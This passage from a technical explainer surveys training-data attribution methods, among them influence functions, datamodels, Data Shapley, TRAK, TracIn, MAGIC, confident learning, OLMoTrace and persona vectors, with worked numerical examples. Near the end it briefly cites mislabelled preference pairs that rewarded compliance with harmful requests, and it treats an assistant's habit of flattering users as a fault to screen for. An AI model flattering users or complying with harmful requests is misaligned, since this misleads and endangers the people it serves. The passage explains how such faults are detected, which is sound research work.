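The lists themselves also have limits. Some passages scored highly because of a handful of words and looked irrelevant, so the researchers filtered them out before choosing which to show. They do not know whether these scores were errors or real influence. Many of the outputs also came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, while the calculations used pretrained models. The results therefore concern how a response became available to the assistant, not why fine-tuning made the assistant choose it. Grosse and colleagues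 also left attention out of the calculations. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that leaving out attention lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 on a model with about 1.6 million parameters.

### Current software and its cost

Developers can now use existing software libraries for these calculations instead of writing their own code. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of the same name and compares it with three others. On four H200 graphics processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each, dattri-LLM ran EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for LogIX, 7 billion for Bergson and 3 billion for Kronfluence.

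Much of the difference comes from compression. EK-FAC stores more numbers than the layer has weights, over five times as many for the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. In these tests, dattri-LLM and LogIX shrank the inputs and output gradients of each layer to 64 numbers each before building the tables, while Kronfluence and Bergson kept them at full size. When Liu and colleagues ran full-size EK-FAC on a model with 410 million parameters, their library took 223 seconds for one output, Bergson took 278 and Kronfluence took 347. These closer results are probably the fairer comparison, although Liu and colleagues were testing their own software against its competitors.

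On a model with 110 billion parameters, dattri-LLM processed 5.6 passages a second. At that rate, scanning 10 million passages, as Grosse and colleagues did, would take about three weeks on the four processors. The scan might take less time, because the measured rate includes the time spent fitting the approximation, which only has to be done once.

Liu and colleagues also measured how compression affects the scores. They trained three language models further on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The agreement in the table is the rank correlation between EK-FAC's scores and the actual changes in loss, averaged over 64 test passages. It would be 1 if the scores ranked all 50 passages correctly. The times are for scoring all 64 test passages on one processor.

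| Model | Full-size EK-FAC: agreement | Full-size EK-FAC: time | Compressed EK-FAC: agreement | Compressed EK-FAC: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.664 | 17 seconds | 0.699 | 15 seconds |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.434 | 447 seconds | 0.420 | 50 seconds |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 0.402 | 3,444 seconds | 0.303 | 126 seconds |

Compression did not reduce agreement on the smallest model, but on the largest it reduced agreement by a quarter while making the calculation 27 times faster. Even without compression, agreement was lower for the larger models. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this test above 7 billion parameters, so their run at 110 billion shows that the calculation is feasible at that size but leaves the accuracy of its scores untested. On GPT-2, a method that follows the model through training, of the kind described in the next section, reached an agreement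 of 0.845 but took 1,137 seconds.

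## Estimating the effect of data from retraining and from the training run

Influence functions assume that a model is at a minimum of its loss, but developers usually stop training a network before it gets there. To avoid this assumption, researchers can retrain the model many times on different parts of the data and record how its output changes. They can also trace how each example changed the parameters during the original training run. Retraining gives more direct evidence, but doing it thousands of times takes more compute than most developers have.

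### Fitting a formula to many trained models

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) try to predict a model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. They train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on one chosen input, and fit a linear formula to the results. This formula is called a datamodel, and its weights serve as attribution scores for the training examples.

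Suppose a developer has three training examples, A, B and C, and measures how often a model shows some behaviour. The rate is 0.7 after training on A and B, 0.6 after A and C, and 0.3 after B and C. If each example adds a fixed amount, then

a + b = 0.7

a + c = 0.6

b + c = 0.3

Adding the equations shows that the three weights sum to 0.8, so a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and c is 0.1. A model trained on all three examples should show the behaviour at a rate of 0.8. If the developer trains one and measures 0.8, the formula has correctly predicted a result it was not fitted to.

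The formula fails when examples overlap. Suppose A and B are copies of each other, either one is enough for a rate of 0.6, and C adds 0.2. A and B together give 0.6, and either one with C gives 0.8, so the formula assigns weights of 0.3 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.5 to C. The predicted rate for all three examples is then 1.1, which is impossible, while the true rate is 0.8.

Ilyas and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 for training. For one test photograph x, the datamodel predicts the output of a network trained on a subset S as

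g(S) = w₀ + Σ_{i ∈ S} wᵢ

They chose the weights to minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ (g(Sⱼ) − f(x; Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where m is the number of networks and f(x; Sⱼ) is the measured output of the network trained on subset j. The output was the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The penalty λ pushes most weights to zero. Without it, 300,000 networks gave worse predictions for new subsets than 10,000 networks did with the best λ.

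The researchers trained each of the 300,000 networks on a random half of the data. Training one network took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train about 40,000 a day and the whole set in about a week. The researchers used the same networks for all 10,000 test photographs.

On new random halves, the predicted and measured margins had a correlation above 0.99. The correlation is this high partly because it pools easy and hard photographs, and a formula that ignored the subset could still predict a high margin for an easy photograph. In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training photographs that seemed relevant to a test photograph, retrained, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the removed photographs' weights. The correlation was 0.96.

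Some predictions depended on very few training photographs. For a fifth of 300 test photographs, the researchers estimated that removing fewer than 40 chosen training photographs would make networks, on average, misclassify the test photograph. The best alternative method they tried needed more than 600. When they retrained networks without the chosen photographs, the misclassification occurred for over 90% of the 300 test photographs.

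A datamodel describes a training procedure, not one particular network. It predicts the average output of networks trained with different random seeds.

### Data Shapley

The leave-one-out effect is also misleading when A and B are copies. Removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, but removing both lowers the rate from 0.8 to 0.2. *Data Shapley* (2019) avoids this by applying the Shapley values described earlier to training examples instead of features. v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the subset S, and an example's value is the average change in performance from adding it to the training set, taken over every possible order of adding the examples.

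If we measure performance by the behaviour rate, A adds 0.6 when it joins before B and nothing when it joins after B, so its value is 0.3. B also gets 0.3 and C gets 0.2, so the three values add up to the full 0.8. According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), this is the only way of assigning value that satisfies a certain set of axioms, and people increasingly treat it as a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

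A fair division of credit does not necessarily show a developer what to repair. For example, A has a value of 0.3, but deleting it alone would have no effect. The method also requires a lot of computation. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) lists Data Shapley and datamodels among the methods that need thousands or tens of thousands of trained models. A later variant, In-Run Data Shapley, assigns credit within a single training run.

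### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues also proposed what has become the usual yardstick for attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Let τᵢ be the score that a method gives to training example i. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it, and

LDS = rank correlation between f(x; Sⱼ) and Σ_{i ∈ Sⱼ} τᵢ

over a set of random subsets Sⱼ. Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each, and averaged the five outputs to reduce the effect of the random seed. They then averaged the LDS over many test inputs.

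In the original example with A, B and C, the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 rank the three pairs correctly and get an LDS of 1. If another method gave scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, it would predict 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 for pairs whose measured rates were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and its LDS would be −0.5. The LDS compares only rankings, so a method can have a high LDS and still be wrong about the size of every effect. For example, scores of 50, 20 and 10 would also get an LDS of 1.

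### Approximating datamodels with a few networks

TRAK estimates datamodel weights without training thousands of networks. It begins by replacing the trained network with a linear approximation around its final parameters θ̂:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + ∇f(x; θ̂)ᵀ (θ − θ̂)

This turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels or words, and statisticians already have a good formula for the leave-one-out effect in logistic regression.

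The gradients have one entry for every parameter, so TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix that shortens it to k numbers. This approximately preserves the products between gradients, which are what the formula needs. Write φ(x) for the shortened gradient of the test input, φᵢ for that of training example i, and Φ for the table of all the φᵢ. If the network gives example i's correct label a probability of pᵢ, the score is

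τᵢ = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

This closely resembles an influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. If k is 1,000, that matrix has only a million entries. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives little weight to examples that the network already fits well.

TRAK then averages its results over several networks, each trained on a different random subset, and sets the smallest scores to zero. On image classifiers and the language model BERT, its LDS was comparable to that of datamodels, and it used on average less than a hundredth of the computation. Park and colleagues also applied it to a language model with 300 million parameters.

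### Adding up the steps of a training run

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, needs no extra training runs. When a training step uses example z, the parameters move by −η∇L(z, θ), so the loss on a test input x falls by about

η ∇L(x, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

TracIn adds up these amounts over the steps that used z.

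Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and the loss ½(θ − z)² from the earlier example of the mean. It trains with a step size of 0.1, first on the value 10 and then on the value 2. The test point is 4. Training on the 10 moves θ to 1, and TracIn predicts that the test loss will fall by 0.1 × (0 − 4) × (0 − 10) = 4. It actually falls by 3.5, from 8 to 4.5. Training on the 2 moves θ to 1.1, and the test loss falls by 0.295, close to the predicted 0.3.

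This calculation assumes that training uses plain gradient descent on one example at a time, an assumption that *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. In practice, software computes the products at only a few saved checkpoints and adds them up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may make the estimates less accurate.

TracIn also does not account for how later training changes an example's effect. If the run had skipped the 10, θ would have ended at 0.2 instead of 1.1, and the final test loss would have been 7.22 instead of 4.205. The true effect of the 10 was therefore 3.015, whereas its TracIn score is 4. The step on the 2 undid a tenth of the shift that the 10 caused. After fifty such steps, only about 0.5% of the shift would remain, but the TracIn score of the 10 would still be 4.

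### Following an example to the end of training

Unrolling tracks an example's effect through every later step. If a run of T steps uses example z at step s, removing z from that step should raise the test loss by about

η_s ∇L(x, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇L(z, θ_s)

where H_t is the Hessian for the batch at step t. Each factor I − ηH gives the part of the shift that survives one step, which was 0.9 in the example. The formula gives 0.1 × (1.1 − 4) × 0.9 × (0 − 10) = 2.61 for the value 10, which is closer to the true 3.015 than TracIn's score is.

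Exact unrolling normally requires the parameters from every step, which take up too much memory for a large model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an approximate version called SOURCE that needs only a few checkpoints, six in the paper's experiments. SOURCE divides the training run into segments. Within each segment, it treats gradients and curvature as stationary and independent, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains.

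One parameter is enough to show how this differs from an influence function. Suppose the curvature is h and an example pulls with gradient g at each of K steps. The total movement has size

g × (1 − (1 − ηh)^K) / h

With a step size of 0.1, a curvature of 1 and 50 steps, this is 0.995g, almost the same as the g/h that an influence function gives. If the curvature is 0.01, this is only 4.9g, but the influence function gives 100g because it assumes that training continued until the parameter stopped moving.

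SOURCE can also treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments. An influence function calculated on both datasets together assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, but the model may have forgotten some of what it learned in pretraining. Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models trained in stages or stopped early.

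### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative exactly instead of approximating it by segments. They give each training example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. The final output is then a function f(w), and MAGIC predicts

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

where f(1) is the output when every weight is 1. The software finds the derivatives by working backwards from the end of training. In the example with the values 10 and 2, the slope of the test loss at the end is −2.9. Raising the weight of the 2 by one unit would move θ by 0.1, so its derivative is −0.29. Going back through that step multiplies −2.9 by 0.9. Raising the weight of the 10 by one unit would move θ by 1, so its derivative is −2.61, and removing the 10 should raise the loss by 2.61, as before.

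MAGIC fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so it estimates how one specific model would have differed if trained on other data. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by dropping a random 1% of the training examples. Its LDS was 0.96 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached about 0.25. They also tested it on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. There, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also roughly the right size, but they became less accurate when the researchers dropped 20% of the data.

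These results probably exaggerate MAGIC's advantage for other purposes, because the test used a single fixed seed, whereas TRAK is designed to predict an average over random seeds. When Liu and colleagues removed one passage at a time from GPT-2's training data, agreement with retraining was 0.833 for MAGIC and 0.845 for AdamW-influence, a faster method described below.

MAGIC's main drawback is that each output needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This took 15 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network, but for a model that took a month to train, explaining one output would take three to five months on the same hardware. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single CIFAR-10 output. But their running time hardly rises with more outputs, so MAGIC would lose its speed advantage somewhere between 20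 and 100 outputs.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles the change in output. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the rest of training was smooth after a few hundred initial steps, but MAGIC then cannot score the data used in those steps.

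### Where trajectory estimates go wrong

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well unrolling predicts the effect of removing an example from one training step. Of the errors caused by mismatches between the formula and the actual training, the largest came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Unrolling formulas usually assume plain gradient descent, but most developers of modern models use AdamW, which keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the gradient's recent size. If one parameter's gradients are always 100 times larger than another's, plain gradient descent moves it 100 times as far, while AdamW moves both about the same distance.

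Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence, a formula for AdamW, and compared the estimates from both formulas with the results of retraining. The table shows the rank correlations for three of their models at the largest and smallest step sizes they tried.

| Model | Step size | Plain formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
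| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The corrected formula was always better, but still poor at large step sizes. Like the other methods, it approximates a curved response with a straight line, which is less accurate for large steps. The errors also accumulate over the run. On the handwritten digits, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly if the batch came near the end of training, but much less well if it came early. Scores for data from early in a long run therefore need the most caution.

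Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error of each score without retraining. On small image networks, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. The study did not cover MAGIC, which differentiates through the actual AdamW updates but relies on the same straight-line approximation. The study's largest model had about a billion parameters, but Liu and colleagues have since run AdamW-influence on one with 7 billion.

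### Working backwards from an output

Swapping the training example and the test example leaves an influence function unchanged, because the Hessian is symmetric. A developer can therefore train the model on an output and see which training texts it affects. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions. They make one copy of the model and take ten steps that make the output more likely, then make another copy and take ten steps that make it less likely. Both copies move less along parameters that matter a lot for the training data. The score for a training text z is

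|L(z, θ₋) − L(z, θ₊)|

where θ₋ and θ₊ are the parameters of the two copies. If the loss on a text is 2.8 under one copy and 3.3 under the other, the text scores 0.5. The absolute value discards the direction of the effect, so a high score does not tell a developer whether the text made the output more likely or less likely.

The method does not need a gradient for each training text, but it has to run the two copies over the whole training set for every output. Berdoz and colleagues tested it on GPT-2-style models they had trained on Wikipedia abstracts or on books. They took one training step on the top-ranked texts and measured how much the output's probability changed. For Wikipedia, BM25's top text changed the probability by 159% and their method's top text by 134%, but their method did better with three or more texts. For books, their method's top 20 texts changed the probability by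 471%, and those of the next-best method by 259%.

This test probably favours the method, because both measure how training on one text affects the model's loss on another. The researchers also retrained the book model without the top-ranked texts, which raised the loss on the outputs more than removing the texts chosen by other methods did. This is better evidence, but they tried it on only four outputs.

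The table compares the methods. The model sizes are lower bounds, since other researchers may have applied a method to larger models.

| Method | What it estimates | Training runs needed | Largest model, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Average output after training on a given subset | 300,000 for CIFAR-10 with random halves | ResNet-18, about 11 million parameters |
| Data Shapley | An example's average contribution to performance over subsets | Thousands or more | Impractical for large networks |
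| TRAK | An approximation to datamodel weights | Several | Gemma-2B, about 2 billion, with LoRA |
| TracIn | The fall in test loss at the steps that used an example | One, with checkpoints | 110 billion, in a speed test with one checkpoint |
| SOURCE | The effect of removing an example, approximated by segments | One, with about six checkpoints | GPT-2, 124 million |
| AdamW-influence | The effect of removing an example from one step of a specific run | One, with a record of the run | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
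| MAGIC | The effect of changing an example's weight in a specific run | One, plus three to five times its cost for each output | Gemma-2B, about 2 billion, with LoRA |
| Bidirectional gradient optimisation | The change in a training text's loss when the model moves towards or away from an output | One, plus two passes over the data for each output | A GPT-2-style model |

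## The view that the data should be read, checked and searched directly

Some researchers want developers to examine the data itself before they estimate the effect of any example, because a wrong label is much easier to verify than such an estimate. A radiologist can look at an X-ray labelled as pneumonia and see that it shows none. If an influence function estimates that removing one email would lower a model's loss by 0.002, a developer has to retrain the model to check the estimate.

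Several of the faults described so far were visible in the data. Zech and colleagues found the reversed X-rays by looking through the images, and Anthropic found the wrong label behind the answer 48 in its training records. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes another case in OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Part of its training used 378,341 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. In some pairs, the response marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

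Anyone who reads such a pair can see what is wrong with it. But reading them all, at 30 seconds each, would take a person more than 3,000 hours, so a developer needs a way to choose which to read first.

### Ranking by loss

The simplest way to find wrong labels is to start with the examples that have the highest training loss. The model easily fits most examples because they resemble others with the same label, but a mislabelled example resembles examples with a different label, so its loss tends to be higher.

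Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, flipped 10% of the labels in three time-series datasets and simulated a reviewer who checks a tenth of the examples. A reviewer who started with the highest losses found 94% of the flipped labels in an artificial dataset of anomalies, 88% in recordings of pen movements and 71% in engine data. A reviewer who checked at random found about 10%. On all three datasets, the best ranking by influence functions uncovered fewer flipped labels than ranking by loss. Koh and Liang found the opposite with their spam emails, but they ranked each email by its influence on its own loss, which Mercier and colleagues do not appear to have tried.

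Loss ranking depends on the model having learned the task. When Mercier and colleagues flipped half the labels in the anomaly dataset, the model's accuracy fell to 17%, and checking the tenth of the data with the highest loss found only 3% of the flipped labels. The task has two classes, so a model with 17% accuracy usually predicts the wrong class. The correct labels would then have had the highest loss, which probably explains why the ranking did worse than chance.

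A large network can also memorise a wrong label if it trains for long enough. The loss on that example then falls close to zero, and the example drops to the bottom of the list.

### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used to check benchmarks, deals with memorisation by using only predictions for examples the model did not train on. A developer divides the data into four parts, trains a model on three and uses it to predict the labels of the fourth. Repeating this until each part has been held out once gives a prediction for every example.

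Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, then calculate a threshold for each class j:

t_j = average of p(j | x) over all examples x labelled j

where p(j | x) is the probability that the model gives to class j. Suppose three images have the label "dog", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for dog. The threshold for dog is their average, 0.70. An image labelled "cat" gets 0.75 for dog. The model is more confident that this image shows a dog than it is, on average, about the images with that label, so the method flags it. It would not flag an image labelled "cat" that got 0.65 for dog, even though the model considers a dog more likely than a cat.

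The cruder method of flagging every example where the model's prediction disagrees with the label works badly if the model is overconfident about one class. If the model gives almost every image a high probability of being a dog, most of the cats would be flagged. In confident learning, the images labelled "dog" would also get higher probabilities, which would raise the threshold for dog.

The next step is to count the confident cases in a table, with a row for each given label and a column for each likely true label. If an example passes the thresholds of several classes, it counts towards the most probable one. If it passes none, the method leaves it out. Suppose that 60 of 100 images labelled "cat" count as cats, 15 count as dogs and 25 pass neither threshold. The method flags the 15. It can also estimate how many of the 100 labels are wrong by assuming that the 25 uncounted images divide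 in the same proportions:

15 / (60 + 15) × 100 = 20

A developer who wants to check 20 images can pick those where the probability of dog exceeds the probability of cat by the most.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The model's probabilities can be inaccurate, as long as the errors don't move an example across a threshold. The proof also assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. Leopards may be more likely to be mislabelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the chance of each mistake must be the same for every leopard.

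The software that labelled X-rays by matching words breaks this assumption, because its mistakes depended on the wording of the report. If enough of them affected similar patients, the model could predict the wrong labels with high confidence, and the method would not flag them.

A flagged label may also be defensible. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the problem is that the dataset has both classes. ImageNet also has two classes for the maillot, a kind of swimsuit. A person has to decide whether to change the label, merge the classes or leave both alone.

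### A few trusted examples

When wrong labels are consistent with each other, the data alone may not reveal them, and a developer needs outside information. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) assumes that an expert has carefully verified a few examples, too few to train a good model. Its method looks for the smallest change to the training labels that would make a newly trained model's predictions match the expert's labels.

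Let Y be the existing labels, Y′ a proposed set of labels and θ(Y′) the parameters of a model trained on Y′. In simplified form, the method chooses Y′ to minimise

(loss of θ(Y′) on the trusted examples) + (loss of θ(Y′) on the training examples with labels Y′) + γ × (difference between Y′ and Y)

The first term makes the model agree with the expert, the second makes the new labels consistent with each other, and the third keeps most of the old labels. The software begins with a γ so high that it changes very few labels, then halves γ repeatedly until it has flagged as many examples as the expert is willing to check. It also suggests a new label for each flagged example.

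In one test, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 points along a wave with two peaks and turned the second peak upside down, which gave 24 points the wrong value. They supplied only three trusted points, all near one side of that peak. Their method flagged wrong values across the whole peak, while influence functions flagged points near the trusted ones and missed half the errors. The second term probably made the difference, because correcting only one side of the peak would leave a jump in the middle that the model could not fit.

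They also simulated an annotator with poor eyesight by having a network label blurred copies of 400 handwritten digits, of which it got 133 wrong. With 160 trusted images, the method suggested the correct digit for more than half of the wrong labels within its first 200 flags. This is a harder test than randomly flipped labels, since a blurred 1 is more likely to look like a 7 than an 8. But the method needed four trusted images for every ten training images, which would take a lot of work to verify for a large dataset.

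A test on loan decisions is harder to interpret. Earlier work had suggested that the lender was biased against young applicants. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the decisions about older applicants and counted a label as wrong whenever it differed from this model's prediction. By this standard, 96 of the 340 decisions in the training set were wrong. The method found these better than the alternatives did, but they are departures from how the lender treated older applicants, and the lender may have had good reasons for some of them that the data don't record.

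A model can get a trusted example wrong even when every training label is right. The model may be too simple for the task, or so flexible that it fits noise, or the trusted example may come from a region with little training data. Zhang and colleagues constructed all three cases, and in each one every label their method flagged was correct. The method also assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks.

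### Duplicates and leakage

Leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that will not be available when people use the model, or that should have been kept for the test. It raises the test score, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to suspect it. In a 2023 review, Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage had affected at least 294 publications in 17 disciplines.

Sometimes a column of the data leaks the answer. For example, a model that predicts whether a train will be late may have access to a column recording how many minutes late it was. Such a column is easy to spot by reading the list of inputs and asking when each value becomes known. Leakage can also occur when the developer splits records at random and the model trains on events that happened after those in the test.

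Duplicates are the most direct form. Suppose a model gets 80% of new questions right, but 20% of the test questions also appear in its training data and it has memorised all of those. Its score will be

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 84%

Software finds exact copies by computing a short code for every text and looking for matching codes. Changing one comma gives a different code, so for near copies it compares overlapping runs of words instead. If A is the set of runs in one text and B the set in the other, a common measure of similarity is

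|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of runs the texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. With runs of three words, "the patient has a collapsed lung" and "the patient has a punctured lung" each have four runs. They share two of a total of six, so their similarity is 1/3. A translated test question would share almost none and would go unnoticed.

Outsiders can't search training data that a company keeps secret, but they can sometimes infer what it contains from the probabilities the model assigns to a text. The Min-K% method takes the least probable tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, perhaps the lowest 20%, and averages their log-probabilities. A text the model has never seen usually contains a few very improbable tokens, so a high average suggests that the model may have trained on the text. This evidence is indirect, because a predictable text can also score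 highly without having been in the training data.

### Searching the corpus with words

A developer who wants to know where a language model learned something can treat its output as a search query and its training data as the collection to search. BM25, the standard text-search score mentioned earlier, ranks a document d for a query q by

score(q, d) = Σ_{t ∈ q} IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / m))

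where t is a word in the query, f is the number of times it appears in the document, |d| is the document's length and m is the average length. The constants k₁ and b are often about 1.5 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare words. With N documents, of which n contain the word, a common version is

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In a collection of a million documents, a word that appears in ten of them has a weight of about 11.5, and a word that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.69. Each repetition of a word within a document adds less than the one before. In a document of average length, one appearance multiplies the weight by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and the factor never exceeds 2.5. In a document of twice the average length, one appearance multiplies the weight by only 0.69, because a longer document is more likely to contain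 any given word by chance.

BM25 is cheap, and a developer can see which words produced a high score. But it treats "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" as unrelated. Embedding similarity addresses this by comparing the embeddings u and v of two texts:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Texts with similar meanings usually have a high cosine even if they share no words. But texts about the same subject may also have a high cosine when they contradict each other, and it is hard to tell why a particular pair has a high cosine.

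### Verbatim matches in the full training data

OLMoTrace looks for passages that a model's response shares word for word with its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading through all of this for each response would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index prepared in advance. The index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. Suppose the response contains "the space needle opened", which falls between the neighbouring entries "the space needle near" and "the space needle was". No other entry can match more of the phrase from its start than these two do, so the longest match starting at "the" is "the space needle". OLMoTrace therefore needs only one lookup for each position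 in the response.

The system then works through five steps:

1. It finds every match made up of whole words that does not run across a sentence or line break and is not part of a longer match.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For a response of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
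3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, with the user's prompt and the response together as the query.

In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, and the top document averaged 1.82. An earlier version of the system had received similar ratings from a human expert. Many documents were therefore only partly relevant, although all contained an exact match.

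When OLMo solved a maths competition problem, OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the fine-tuning data. The match shows that OLMo had seen the step in training, but a model that had learned the general formula could have written the same line. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents it finds as causes of the response, or even as evidence that the response is true.

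The search also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

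*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to examine moral judgements by OLMo 2. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. The low share for decisions is weak evidence that the model doesn't copy them, because a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it, and a one-word verdict would match very many documents whether or not the model had copied it.

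### Steerling's search for similar passages

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, comes with its own search of the training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues designed the model so that its predictions pass through a layer of named concepts (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). A developer can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the score of an output word, but the training-data search offers no such exact calculation.

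To prepare the search, the researchers divided 1.5 trillion tokens of training text into about 11 billion chunks, and a separate model turned each chunk into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. They compressed each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64, but the index still takes up 808 gigabytes. To search from a chunk of Steerling's output, the software averages Steerling's internal activations over that chunk. These activations are not comparable with the stored embeddings, so a small network trained for the purpose converts the average into the same kind of embedding. The software then returns the training chunks whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it.

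The index approximates an exact search well. For 1,000 chunks from the index, it returned the chunk itself among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. But the queries were embeddings already in the index, so the test does not measure how well the small network converts Steerling's activations, or whether the chunks affected the output.

Madsen and colleagues call the method a scalable proxy for influence, not a causal account. It does not estimate what would happen if a chunk were missing from the training data. They consider it intractable at this scale to compute the inverse Hessian that classical influence functions need. Approximations such as EK-FAC avoid the exact inverse, but a developer would still have to compute a gradient for each of 11 billion chunks. Guide Labs instead assumes that chunks sharing concepts with the output will have similar representations. The results are therefore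 useful for finding related text, such as the likely source of a factual claim, but a chunk can share every concept with an output without having affected it.

### Scoring data for a behaviour

Searching the training data with one output helps less when the fault is a general habit, such as flattery. A developer then needs a score for how strongly each training example expresses or encourages the habit.

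One option is a probe. The developer collects texts with and without the behaviour, runs them through the model and records the activations h. Training the probe finds weights w and a constant c so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + c)))

is close to 1 for texts with the behaviour and close to 0 for the others. The probe can then score every example in the training data. It may learn the wrong distinction, however. If all the flattering texts in the collection are also long, it might simply detect length.

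Persona vectors, which came out of research at Anthropic in 2025, need only a description of a trait in ordinary language. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, software uses the description to obtain responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and subtracts the average activations:

v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without the trait)

To screen a training example with prompt x and response y, the software compares y with the response y′ that the model would have given before training. The score is

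(h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) · v / ‖v‖

If the model already flatters users as much as the example does, the score is about zero, because training on the example would not make the model more flattering. A high score means the example is more flattering than the model's own response. The score can flag examples that a filter based on the text alone would miss.

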